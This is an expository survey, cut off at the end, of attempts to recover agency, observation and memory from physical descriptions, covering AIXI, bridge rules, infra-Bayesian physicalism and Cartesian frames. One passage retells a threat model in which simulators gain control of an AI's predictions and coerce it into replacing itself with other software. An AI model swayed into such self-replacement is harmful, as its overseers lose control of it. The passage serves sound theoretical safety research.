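# Recovering agency, observation and memory from physical descriptions of the world

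## What does physics leave out that a model of an agent needs?

A physical theory specifies the possible states of the world and the laws by which one state leads to the next. A theory of rational action starts with an agent that receives observations, remembers them and chooses what to do. Both theories should apply to people, animals and robots, since these are made of ordinary matter. But the equations of electromagnetism have no term for what a camera sees or for what a robot could have done instead.

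Several lines of research try to derive the missing terms from a third-person description, which gives the world's states and laws without singling out an observer. These terms are first-person notions, which make sense only relative to an agent, namely its observations, options, memory and way of choosing. There are four main approaches. Cartesian frames arrange possible worlds in a table of an agent's options against its environment's. A second approach defines action and perception inside Markov chains, processes whose next state depends, possibly with chance, only on the present one. A third gives physical accounts of what makes a state a record of the past. The fourth, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel that locates agents by determining which programs the physical world runs.

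### One room, described twice

Take a room with a heater and a crude thermostat, and suppose that four binary digits fix the whole state of this small world. The first digit is 1 when the room is warm. The second is 1 when a metal strip has bent in the heat. The third is the content of a one-digit register, and the fourth is 1 when the relay that powers the heater is closed. Time runs in ticks, and at each tick four things happen at once:

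- the room becomes warm if the relay was closed, and cold if it was open;
- the strip takes the value that the room had;
- the register takes the value that the strip had;
- the relay opens if strip and register were both 1, and closes otherwise.

From 0001, the world goes through 1001, 1101, 1111, 1110, 0110 and 0010, then returns to 0001 and repeats. This third-person description is complete as physics, because anyone with the four rules and one row of digits can compute every later row.

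An engineer would instead say of the same rows that the thermostat observes whether the room is warm, remembers its previous observation, and switches the heater off after two warm readings in a row. To say this, the engineer has to add a boundary that puts the last three digits inside the thermostat and the first digit outside. The engineer also has to label the digits, so that the strip counts as an observation and the relay as an action, and treat the register as representing an earlier reading. Finally, the relay must have options, so that it makes sense to say it could have stayed closed, even though the rules allow each row exactly one successor.

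The rules do not force any of these choices. If we call the relay's position an observation and the room's temperature an action, the room becomes an agent that warms up whenever it observes a closed relay. This description is odd, but it fits every row. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system is an agent depends on prior commitments, which the paper calls a reference frame, and that the boundary of nearly any agent can plausibly be drawn in many places. *Agency in Physics* (2020) makes a similar argument about options. On this view, treating the relay as free means ignoring the physical links that tie it to the strip and the register, so agency is part of how we describe events and not a further fact about them. If that is right, a derivation cannot find agency in the rows as it can find a temperature. It could still show which descriptions the physics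 permits, and why the engineer's is better than the one that makes the room an agent.

### The agent-environment model and AIXI

Most formal work avoids the problem by taking the agent as given. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) states the standard definition, in which an agent and an environment interact in cycles. In cycle k, the agent sends out an action y_k and the environment reacts with a perception x_k. The history after cycle k is the sequence y_1 x_1 … y_k x_k. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. The environment is likewise a function, or a probability distribution, that produces a perception from the history and the latest action. Each perception consists of an ordinary observation and a number called the reward, and the agent should maximize the sum of its rewards.

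In this agent-environment model, the two parties can be Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. Each machine writes on a tape that the other reads, and each has a work tape that the other cannot access. Hutter notes that the definition is symmetric between the two machines until rewards are added, which is why the room and the thermostat could trade places above. Rewards break the symmetry because humans will take the role of the environment and want to dictate what counts as good.

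In this model, the history is both the record of what happened and what the agent acts on, so the agent's memory is perfect by definition. The model therefore cannot represent a register that holds a 1 by accident.

AIXI is the best-known idealisation of such an agent when the environment is unknown. It considers every program q that could be the environment. In Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, each program starts with the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI then drops every program that contradicts the history so far and takes the action with the highest total reward, up to some horizon, in a weighted average over the remaining programs. The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction and formalise Occam's razor by giving simpler environments more weight.

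AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more reward on average over all computable environments with these weights, although others can get more in particular environments (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). Nobody can build AIXI, because neither it nor the weights are computable. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats practical approximation as the main research interest in this framework. The difficulties below would remain even with unlimited computing power.

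### What "embedded" means

Hutter introduces AIXI as an agent "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment". Here "embedded" means only that the agent exchanges signals with its environment, but in later work it means that the agent is part of its environment.

Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy acts in the real world. Her decision is itself a fact about the world she is trying to influence, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for her to compare it with the others. An embedded agent like Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve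 itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. AIXI resembles Alexei. It is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI itself.

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) had already described the practical consequences, using two Turing machines, Alice and Everett. Alice, the agent, can form hypotheses only about which bits Everett will send her. She cannot represent the possibility that Everett writes on her work tape, or that a pill erases her memories. A volcano is dangerous to a real robot mainly because it destroys the robot, not because it sends unhelpful bits to its sensors. Bensinger called a procedure Cartesian, after Descartes, if it treats the reasoner as separate from the physical universe.

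Recent theory removes part of this separation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that holds beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes both the agent's own policy and its environment. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and its own behaviour becomes evidence about others who resemble it. With a mathematical device called a reflective oracle, these universes can contain other agents of the same type. This is an advance on AIXI for situations with several agents. But a universe in this framework is still a process that emits actions and percepts, so somebody has already decided which events are the agent's actions and which are its percepts. In the thermostat example, the digits would already be labelled.

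### Bridge rules

The simplest way to join physics to an agent is to keep the agent-environment model and add a bridge rule, which translates physical states into the agent's observations and the agent's actions into physical changes. For the thermostat, the rule is just that the second digit is the observation and the fourth is the action. For a robot that learns modern physics, the rule would have to translate quantum fields into the pixel values of one particular camera, and motor commands into changes in those fields.

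This way of stating the problem goes back to a sequence of posts on naturalised induction that Bensinger wrote for the forum LessWrong in 2013 and 2014. Kosoy attributes the name "naturalised induction" to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The problem is how a reasoner should learn from evidence if its own computations are processes in the world it reasons about. Bensinger's summary treats the limits of Solomonoff induction, and of AIXI in particular, as essential to defining the problem. In these posts, a bridge hypothesis is a bridge rule that the agent holds with some probability and can revise. An agent does not know for certain what hardware it runs on, and the hardware may change.

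Bensinger used an imaginary agent, Cai, which lives in a grid of coloured tiles, to illustrate what bridge hypotheses should do. If Cai's hypothesis ties its perceptions to its left-hand tile, Cai can work out that damage to that tile would make its later actions worse, so it has a reason to protect the tile without special instruction from its programmers. A good bridge hypothesis would also cover the case where an anvil lands on Cai and its perceptions end. Bensinger left open how to write down or weigh such hypotheses, and expected that no adequate one would ever "fit on a T-shirt".

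Weighing laws against bridge rules is hard, because a bridge rule can encode the observations that the laws are supposed to explain. A world that contains one 0 and one 1, neither of which ever changes, fits any stream of binary observations if the bridge rule lists, tick by tick, which digit the agent sees. This hypothesis has the simplest possible laws but an absurd bridge rule. If bridge rules are penalised too heavily, though, the best hypothesis becomes a world made of the agent's own sensations, which needs no translation into observations. An agent of this kind therefore needs a prior over pairs of laws and bridge rules that strikes the right balance between them, and counting bits is the obvious candidate for setting it.

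### Kosoy and Appel's objections

Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021 as a way to avoid bridge rules. Kosoy explained the motivation to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

Kosoy starts with the length of physical theories. Physicists apply Occam's razor to theories such as quantum field theory, which are short in their own terms. An agent like AIXI can use such a theory as a hypothesis only after adding a translation into its own observations, and Kosoy calls that translation "something monstrous". She and Appel think it probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. If so, the true hypothesis is no longer simple, and the preference for simple hypotheses loses its justification. The agent also starts out not knowing what sort of thing it is. A rule that reads observations off a computer takes about as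 long to specify as one that reads them off a clump of dust in outer space, so the agent initially finds it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the computer.

A long bridge rule would do little harm if every hypothesis needed one of the same length, but some hypotheses gain an advantage by being simple in the agent's terms and contrived in physical terms. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, so that every pixel turns black. The agent's data up to that moment fit ordinary physics, but they fit equally well a theory in which physics is ordinary until all pixels are black, and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. "All pixels are black" is a very short condition in the language of observations. If the whole amendment takes twenty bits to state, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. In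 the language of physics, the amendment would have to pick out one camera among all the matter in the universe, which would take far more bits, so a physicist would give it practically no weight. Even a weight of one in a million could matter, because there are many short conditions of this type, and an agent that takes extreme outcomes into account could let them steer its choices.

The next complaint concerns the agent's origins. Evolution and cosmology explain why there are observers like us, and people count that in the theories' favour. People also use these theories to plan, for example when they expect heavy use of antibiotics to breed resistant bacteria. Kosoy told Filan that for a Cartesian agent the events before its existence are undefined. That seems too strong, because a program in AIXI's hypothesis class may well compute billions of years of cosmic history before it outputs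 a first observation. But AIXI's existence can't count as evidence for one program over another, because the agent exists in every hypothesis by assumption.

One objection builds on a problem that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had raised about Solomonoff's weights. A universe with simpler laws than ours might have inhabitants who want influence here and have worked out that we are about to run a powerful AI. They could simulate everything the AI will see and write the result into some elementary quantity of their own physics, such as an analogue of electron spins. Two hypotheses would then fit the AI's data. Under the first, it is in our universe and reads its observations off a camera through a very long bridge rule, while under the second it reads them off those spins through a short one. If the second hypothesis is shorter by 100 bits in total, it is 2^100 (roughly 10^30)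 times as likely, and the AI becomes almost certain that it lives in the simulation.

From then on, the simulators control what the AI expects. They may make the simulation predict a catastrophe unless the AI replaces itself with other software at a certain moment. The prediction is false in our world, but the AI would discover this only after replacing itself. If the AI always obeys a threat, it never tests whether the threat is real.

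Kosoy grants that this sounds absurd and reports finding it more convincing the longer she thinks about it. There is no experimental evidence either way. The argument requires that the simulators can guess a lot about us, and that describing their universe and picking out our AI as their target takes fewer bits than an honest bridge rule. Nobody has measured either length. It does seem solid that if bridge rules are long and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, then any hypothesis with a shortcut to the agent's observations gains an enormous amount of weight, whether or not anybody planned it. Kosoy and Appel do not think their framework makes such attacks impossible, but they expect the honest hypothesis to be at much less of a disadvantage, because the bridge rule no longer adds to its length.

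Their alternative is to write every hypothesis from a bird's-eye view and let the agent search the described universe for places where its own source code runs. The agent does this using a mathematical operation called the bridge transform.

### Is a few hundred bits a lot?

A natural reply to the complaint about length is that Solomonoff induction learns quickly. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gives Solomonoff's theorem that the squared differences between the predicted and the true probabilities, summed over all time, have an expected total below ½ ln 2 · K(μ), up to a constant, where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the true distribution. The bound grows by about 0.35 per bit, so a bridge rule of a thousand bits adds roughly 350 to a bound that covers the agent's entire future. A single camera frame may contain more than a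 thousand bits. On this view, the length of the bridge rule would add to the agent's prediction errors only in its first moments.

Kosoy and Appel anticipated the reply and have several answers. One is that algorithms people can run are less efficient than Solomonoff's ideal. Thompson sampling, for instance, draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true. For simple repeated choices between slot machines, the time required by this method's best-known guarantee grows with the square of the uncertainty in bits, so doubling the bits quadruples the time. Computation also grows, because there are more hypotheses to check.

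They also point out that acting is harder than predicting. In their password game, an agent earns a reward only when it enters the right string of n binary digits, and it may try again after each failure. The password takes only n bits to describe, but finding it takes on the order of 2^n attempts, which is about a million for n = 20 and more than 10^30 for n = 100. Essentially the same game appears in the AIXI literature. Hutter considered environments where the only correct output is a complex one, and proved that for every policy there is such an environment where it errs on nearly all of the roughly 2^K(μ) possibilities before it succeeds. He concluded that no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend on K(μ) alone.

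The game does refute the inference that an environment with a short description can be learned quickly. It is a weaker argument against bridge rules. The game is hard because the feedback is a single digit, nearly always the same one, and Hutter's result applies to any agent with no prior hint of the answer. An agent that searches physics for its own source code would also have to try the passwords one by one. Hutter also observed that an exponential bound can shrink to a small constant if the early perceptions carry enough information about the environment. A camera plausibly provides enough information about how it connects to the world. Learning which commands move which motors is closer to the password game, though the feedback is still much richer.

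A different gap is in the theorem itself, not in the reply.

It bounds the agent's errors in predicting what it will observe after the actions it takes, but not its errors about actions it does not take. Hutter lists this among the obstacles to proving that AIXI learns to act well. The total error can also be small even if one mistake is disastrous. The simulators in Kosoy's story need only one false prediction, at a moment they choose, and until then no evidence counts against their hypothesis. The reply is therefore a good answer to the complaint that long bridge rules slow learning down, but a very weak one to the towel or the simulation, and it does not address the question of origins.

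### Tests for a derivation

To assess any proposal that improves on bridge rules, we need to know what it takes as given and what it recovers. Bridge rules take nearly everything as given: an agent and its boundary, its possible observations and actions, a perfect memory of its history, and a dictionary that ties these to physics. They recover only a forecast of the agent's observations.

The everyday picture of a single agent with a reliable past fails in some cases, which the thermostat example can illustrate.

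- **No agent.** Remove the last three digits and let the sun warm the room. A method that finds agents in physics should be able to return the answer that there are none. A bridge rule has nothing to attach to, and the agent-environment model cannot express the situation.
- **Several copies.** Put two identical rooms side by side, both in state 1101, and let one heater fail at the next tick. Both thermostats have the same memory state, the physical state from which an agent acts, but their rooms will differ. A bridge rule picks out one of them by stipulation and offers no reason for the choice.
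- **False memory.** In the cycle above, the row 0010 follows 0110, so the 1 in the register is left over from a real warm reading. Now let the world begin at 0010. The register again holds a 1, and no warm reading ever took place. The two rows are identical and so are their futures. Only the past separates the true memory from the false one, and the relay responds to the present row alone.

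## Can options and observations be defined from possible worlds?

A bridge rule connects physics to an agent whose observations and actions are already listed. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *Embedded Agency*, proposed starting with fewer assumptions. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of his twelve posts on the subject, starts with a set of possible worlds and adds an agent's free choice among options. Whether the agent can control or observe something then depends only on which options lead to which worlds.

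A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world a · e in W to each pair (a, e). When A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in each cell. A world can be a complete history and an option can be a whole policy, so a cell may cover years of events. Garrabrant avoids calling the rows "actions" and describes them as "possible ways the agent can be".

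Mathematicians call these objects Chu spaces, and the table is like the normal form of a game, with worlds in place of payoffs. A frame is symmetric, like Hutter's pair of Turing machines, because swapping the table's rows and columns swaps the agent and the environment. Many frames can share one set of worlds. Suppose an alarm rings if Alice or Bob presses a button, and the only two worlds are "rings" and "silent". Alice's frame has two rows for her options and two columns for Bob's. The frame for the two as a team has two rows, and only one column because nobody else can affect the alarm. Both frames are correct, and much of the theory is about how such frames relate, for example when one agent is part of another.

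### Control

Let S be any set of worlds, such as those in which the alarm rings. The agent can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S, and can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside it. S is controllable if the agent can do both. Alice can ensure that the alarm rings, but she can't prevent it because Bob may press his button. She therefore does not control the alarm, although the team does.

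These definitions replace the usual list of outputs, so there is no need to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. Both count if the speaker can ensure each of them.

In Garrabrant's main example, an agent either carries an umbrella (u) or does not (n), and the environment is either rainy (r) or sunny (s). The agent chooses without knowing the weather.

| | rain | sun |
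|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |

The slides for Garrabrant's talk *Cartesian Frames* (2020) list seven sets that this agent can ensure: the two rows, the four sets of three worlds, and W itself. Only the two rows, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}, are controllable. A set of three worlds leaves only one world outside it, which is too few to contain a row. The agent therefore controls whether it has an umbrella and nothing else, as one would hope.

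### Observation as the ability to respond

The definition of observing is less obvious. The agent observes whether S holds if, for every two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option a that behaves like a₀ inside S and like a₁ outside S. In symbols, for every e in E:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

Let S be rain, {ur, nr}, and let a₀ be the umbrella and a₁ no umbrella. To observe whether it rains, the agent would need a row with ur under rain and ns under sun. The table has no such row, so the agent can't observe the weather. The only observable sets are the empty set and W, which are trivial because they never require the agent to tell two cases apart.

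Garrabrant had earlier used the same idea to define knowledge. An agent picks a policy that assigns an action to each possible environment, and P is the set of policies it could carry out. A fact, such as whether the sky is blue, sorts the environments into groups. The agent knows the fact if P is closed under conditionals, meaning that whenever we assign a policy from P to each group, the combined policy is also in P. Suppose the agent could always push a red button or always push a green one. To know whether the sky is blue, it must also be able to push the red button when the sky is blue and the green one otherwise.

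Garrabrant then let the environment include the agent itself and asked whether the agent could know its own action. Under this definition, an agent with at least two actions can't. To know its action, it would need a policy of doing b if it does a and doing a otherwise, and no action satisfies that policy.

Unlike in ordinary usage, giving an agent more options can stop it from observing something, and adding further options can restore the observation. An agent that can only carry the umbrella has a single row, so it can satisfy every conditional by doing the same thing again, and it observes everything. If it can also leave the umbrella at home, it observes only the trivial sets. If it has the two policies that depend on the weather as well, it observes the weather. Garrabrant noticed a related oddity in an agent that could work out whether a number is even or whether it is greater than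 2, but not both before it has to act. This agent has more policies than one that learns only whether the number is even, yet under the definition it does not observe whether the number is even, because not every combination of its policies is available. The definition captures whether an agent could respond to a fact in every way, which is narrower than having information about it.

### Seeing the weather, and the meteor

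If the agent sees the weather before it chooses, its frame has four rows.

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | ns |
| umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

Each row is now a controllable set, because every row has another row that shares no worlds with it. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, and whether it has one exactly when it rains. The observable sets are the empty set, rain {ur, nr}, sun {us, ns} and W. Rain and sun are observable because, for any two rows, the table contains the row that copies the first in rain and the second in sun.

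The table does not distinguish real actions from policies built from them, which Garrabrant counts as an advantage. The first two rows can be treated as the actions and the other two as the policies, but one could equally start from "match the rain" and "match the sun" and build the constant options by combining those.

Garrabrant (2020) proved in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that S is observable exactly when the frame splits, up to duplicate rows and columns, into two smaller frames, one whose worlds are all in S and one whose worlds are all outside it. This equivalent definition makes the link to perception more intuitive, because the environment decides which frame the agent faces and the agent fixes an option for each in advance. Here the first frame has only the rain column and the second only the sun column. Each offers two options, so the combined frame has 2 × 2 = 4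 rows.

Now add a third possibility, in which a meteor (m) strikes before the agent is born.

| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | ur | us | m |
| no umbrella | nr | ns | m |
| umbrella only in rain | ur | ns | m |
| umbrella only in sun | nr | us | m |

The agent can still ensure nine sets, but all of them now contain m. For example, it can ensure {ur, us, m}, which means carrying an umbrella if there is no meteor. It can't prevent any of these sets, because every row contains m, so it controls nothing. Its observable sets have grown to eight, which are all the combinations of rain, sun and meteor. It can observe the meteor because its options all agree in that column, which makes the required copying trivial there.

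Both results are strange, but the first has a simple remedy. Garrabrant (2020), in *Committing, Assuming, Externalizing, and Internalizing*, defines an operation that deletes the columns in which an assumption fails. If we assume there is no meteor, the agent gets its four controllable sets back. The second result follows from the definition of observing, and Garrabrant accepts it. Still, the example can represent the possibility that the agent might never have existed, which AIXI's hypotheses can't. To do so, it has to give the agent a choice among four options in a world that does not contain the agent.

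### Why control and observation exclude each other

In the tables above, no set is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant proved that this holds in every frame with at least one column.

Suppose the agent can ensure, prevent and observe S, and pick any column e. Since the agent can prevent S, some row a₀ has a world outside S in that column. Since the agent can ensure S, some row a₁ has a world inside S there. Since the agent can observe S, it has a row a that matches a₀ wherever a's world is in S and matches a₁ wherever it is not. If a · e is in S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is not in S. If a · e is not in S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictions, so no such S exists. The argument doesn't apply to a frame without columns, because every condition on columns then holds trivially.

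The proof needs only one column with worlds both inside and outside S, so it also shows that if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. The environment alone therefore determines whether an observable S holds. The converse is false. In the first umbrella table, the environment alone determines the weather, but the agent can't respond to it. The result about columns also implies that if an agent can both observe and ensure S, then S holds in every world of the table.

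At one extreme, all four umbrella worlds are in one row with four columns, and the agent is a bystander that observes all 16 sets of worlds and controls none. At the other, the worlds are in one column with four rows, and the agent controls 14 of the 16 sets, all except the empty set and W, and observes only those two. This all-powerful agent counts as blind, even though that seems wrong, because its choice could make false whatever it tried to base that choice on.

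Garrabrant thought this result suggested a notion of time. If an agent can respond to a fact but can't affect it, the fact must in some sense come before the choice. When the agent sees the weather, the weather is observable and the umbrella is controllable, so the weather comes first. The order stays the same if we treat the weather as the agent in that table, because it controls whether it rains and can't observe the umbrella. In the first umbrella table, neither side can observe what the other does, so neither comes first.

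These tables do not explicitly record time. Garrabrant compared the method to taking the normal form of a game, deleting the labels, and trying to work out who moved first and who saw what. The method was also modeled on the work of Judea Pearl, who deduces the direction of causes from patterns in a joint probability distribution. It works well with two moves, but it gives only a hint of order, because a single frame sorts facts into observable, controllable and neither without showing the sequence of events within each group.

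### What an agent observes depends on the description

We can make a description of the world coarser by choosing a function that sends each detailed world to a less detailed one and applying it to every entry of the table. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives the example of someone who receives an apple, an orange or chocolate, depending on what is available and whether they ask for chocolate. If the worlds record only how much the person enjoys the snack, and they enjoy apples and oranges equally, the columns for "only apples" and "only oranges" become identical and can merge.

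Such a change can also create observations. In an example from *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, an AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer makes the machine hot. The AI can also guess and stay cold, or waste energy and then guess. In the table, the first letter is P for prime or N for non-prime, the second is A for accurate or I for inaccurate, and the third is H for hot or C for cold.

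| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| compute, answer wrongly | PIH | NIH |
| say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC |
| say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC |
| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

In this frame, the AI can't observe whether the number is prime. To do so, it would need an option that matches answering "prime" while cold when the number is prime, and matches answering "not prime" while cold when it is not. The row for that option would be PAC, NAC, but the frame has no such row because the AI can't be right in both cases without getting hot. If we drop the third letter, the last two rows become duplicates of earlier ones. The remaining four contain every combination of right and wrong answers, so the AI can then observe whether the number is prime.

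Refining a description can only destroy observations, because an agent that observes a fact under a fine description also observes it under any coarser description that can express the fact. Since real perception always leaves some physical trace in the perceiver, agents may have hardly any observations under a complete physical description.

In a table for the thermostat, the rows are the eight possible starting positions of its strip, register and relay, and the columns are a cold and a warm start of the room. The rules determine everything afterwards, so the table contains 16 different histories. No two rows agree in either column, so no row can copy one option in the warm column and another in the cold column, and the thermostat therefore observes nothing at this level.

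We now keep only the room's starting temperature and the relay's position two ticks later from each history. By the rules, the relay is then open if the room started warm and the strip started bent, and closed otherwise. This reduces the eight rows to two. In one, the relay is closed whatever the starting temperature. In the other, it is open after a warm start and closed after a cold one. These rows agree in the cold column, so they already include every combination the definition requires, and the thermostat observes the starting temperature. This matches the engineer's verdict, but to reach it we had to leave out the strip and the register, which carried the information.

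### An agent that learns

So far each agent has chosen once. In a longer process, the rows can be policies and the worlds complete histories, but then the definition of observing becomes too strict. In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second, and Yosef the third. Yosef has eight options, because he can start with 0 or 1 and then follow any of four rules for choosing the last digit given Zoe's. Zoe has four options, because she can write 0, write 1, copy Yosef's first digit or reverse it.

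Zoe's digit is not observable in Yosef's frame, since his first move can't depend on it. But he sees it before his last move. To express this, Garrabrant "externalizes" the first digit, moving the choice of it from Yosef to the environment. He groups Yosef's options by the first digit they produce, which gives two groups of four. The environment then picks the group, and Yosef specifies in advance which member of each group he would use. Yosef now has 4 × 4 = 16 options, one for each way the last digit can depend on the first two. The environment has four distinct columns, one for each combination of the first two digits. Zoe's digit is observable in this new frame.

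For longer processes, Garrabrant takes a series of moments and, for each one, sorts the worlds by what has happened up to then. Externalizing everything up to a given moment produces the frame of the agent from that moment on. He proved that along such a series the observable sets can only grow and the controllable sets can only shrink, so the agent gradually gives up control of the world and gains the ability to respond to it. The theorem takes the order of the moments as given. Garrabrant hoped that one could also recover this order from the frame, by asking how much an agent could decide while observing a given amount, but he left this as a suggestion.

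This is the closest the theory comes to memory, but it differs from memory in several ways. For example, an agent in these frames can't forget what it has observed. If it sees a signal today but will forget it before making a choice next week, the signal doesn't count as observed today, because next week's choice can't depend on it.

Externalizing always lets an agent respond to its own earlier choice, even one it has forgotten. A Yosef who has forgotten his first digit by the time he writes the last one still has the same eight rows in his original table, because a fixed policy already determines the first digit. Externalizing then gives him 16 options, including some that depend on the forgotten digit, whether or not his brain holds any trace of it. However, moving a fact into the environment does not always make it visible to the agent. Garrabrant pointed out to a reader that externalizing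 the rain in the first umbrella table changes nothing, because the agent never controlled the rain.

Frames handle false memories partly correctly. The thermostat whose register holds a 1 by accident behaves exactly like the one that registered a warm room. Since it can't respond to the difference between the two pasts, it can observe at most the digit in the register, not the past reading. But whatever an agent observes in Garrabrant's sense is true, and a frame can't express that the digit represents a reading, so it can't express that the digit misrepresents one.

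### Where the options come from

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes three things as basic: an agent's ability to choose freely between options, a collection of ways in which the options can correspond to world histories, and a notion of when two histories count as the same. From these it derives versions of outputs and inputs and a partial notion of time. It does not derive the options, and they can't be derived from deterministic physics either. If we fix the thermostat's starting state and vary only the room's temperature, its table has one row, so it observes everything but controls nothing. Its table above has eight rows because we let its starting state vary, and the four rules give us no reason to call that variation a choice.

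Frames make the permitted descriptions precise and comparable but don't rank them, so the theory also gives no reason to prefer the engineer's description to the one that makes the room an agent. Swapping the rows and columns of the thermostat's table gives the room's frame, which is just as legitimate. A frame with a single row is a reasonable way to represent a world without agents. But the theory provides no way to show that a single row is right, because anyone may add rows by declaring some part of the world free.

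Garrabrant and colleagues call free choice the "most fundamental building block" of Cartesian frames. They relate it to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that an agent can make true if he pleases. Decision theory is used to find the best act in a set, whereas Cartesian frames describe the set itself and leave out what the agent will or should do. Utilities and predictions could be added later to a theory of what the agent could do. Garrabrant presents the division into agent and environment as a frame placed on the world, to be used as an approximation with known limits, rather than as a fact about the world. Comparing many frames should reveal which features of agency stay the same when the boundary changes.

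Garrabrant also argued for putting choice before belief when he defended the earlier definition of knowledge. If you could do magic if and only if you believed you could, you should believe it. Forming a belief can therefore be a decision with consequences, and a theory that explains belief before it considers decisions will leave this out. The example is contestable, since in a world that reacts directly to an agent's thoughts, any way of thinking could have bad consequences. It gives a reason to study choice and belief together, but hardly one to leave choice unexplained. Garrabrant admitted to being confused about what "could" means. He disliked that his definition of knowledge depends on something as puzzling as free will, but suspected that it has to. Whether such a theory must assume an agent at all is a separate dispute.

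The most serious limit Garrabrant listed concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. A frame needs worlds that are possible but not realized. For a deterministic agent, the worlds in which it takes other options may contradict the laws and the starting state. In the example of two identical thermostats in identical rooms, a frame for one thermostat may include columns in which its twin behaves differently, although the same rules and the same state make that impossible. Garrabrant called extending frames to logical uncertainty a major open problem. He also thought he had only begun to address time. Garrabrant and colleagues add that the framework lacks probabilities over environments, so it can't yet express that an agent maximizes expected utility.

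Garrabrant soon moved on to finite factored sets, a theory that represents a set of worlds as a combination of independent factors and derives an order in time from them. Part of the motivation was again the level of description. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an interview with Filan, Garrabrant said that an agent's model of the future resembles an abstract version of the actual future. A coarse variable is then a deterministic function of a finer one, and the part of Pearl's theory that Garrabrant values most does not allow variables related in this way. In the later post *boundaries vs frames*, he wrote that he cared more about developing the new theory than Cartesian frames, but that it was wrong in one respect, because it could not express the direction in which one thing becomes entangled with another.

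## Can actions, perceptions and agents be found inside a physical process?

Cartesian frames start with an agent that can choose, but a physical law doesn't specify any agents. The Game of Life illustrates this. It is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. One small group of black cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. A glider looks like an object that moves and collides with other objects, but the rule determines the grid's whole future using only the colours of individual cells.

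The Game of Life is a multivariate Markov chain, meaning one whose state consists of many variables. If the rule of such a chain involves chance, it fixes the probabilities of everything that can happen. Biehl (2018), in the thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, describes the resulting puzzle. An agent seems able to make something happen only if the laws of physics leave something open. Biehl accepts the laws and tries to define how regions of space that contain humans differ from regions that don't.

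### Patterns as entities

An engineer who draws a boundary around a thermostat permanently assigns certain variables to it. This method fails for a glider in the Game of Life, which occupies none of its original grid cells after a few steps, and for living cells, which exchange their molecules. Biehl argues that a definition of entities must not rule out anything that some agent does. The definition must therefore allow entities to extend over many places and times, to change which variables they occupy, and to differ or be absent if the world takes another course.

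Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, treat an entity as a pattern that fixes the values of some variables at some times, such as "this cell is black at step 1 and its neighbour is black at step 2". A trajectory is a pattern that fixes every variable at every time, so it describes one complete history of the world. Most patterns are arbitrary, and someone has to choose which ones count as entities. Biehl and Polani call the chosen patterns the entity set. Their definitions of action and perception take this set as given.

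Biehl proposes that each part of an entity should make the other parts more probable, since parts of organisms rarely turn up without the rest. To test a pattern, we split it into parts and divide the probability of the whole by the product of the parts' probabilities. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio measures how strongly the parts belong together under that split. If it is positive for every split, the pattern is an entity. Soap bubbles also pass this test, so an entity need not be an agent.

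The smallest example in the thesis is a world of two binary digits that never change over three ticks. Each of the four starting states has probability ¼. The pattern "the first digit is 0 at all three ticks" has probability ½. If we separate the first tick from the other two, each part has probability ½ and the product is ¼. The whole pattern is twice as probable as that product, which gives 1 bit. Every other division gives at least 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity. "Both digits are 0 at the first tick" is not an entity, because its probability of ¼ equals the product of its parts. Both results are what one would hope for, but the pattern that fixes the first digit at only the first and third ticks also counts as an entity, so an entity can disappear for one tick and come back.

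### Acting when the rule fixes everything

An entity in this sense already contains the results of whatever it did, so there is no freedom left in it. Biehl and Polani look for the freedom in a comparison with other entities. An entity acts at time t if there is a second entity such that:

- the second entity occurs in a different trajectory, which has a positive probability;
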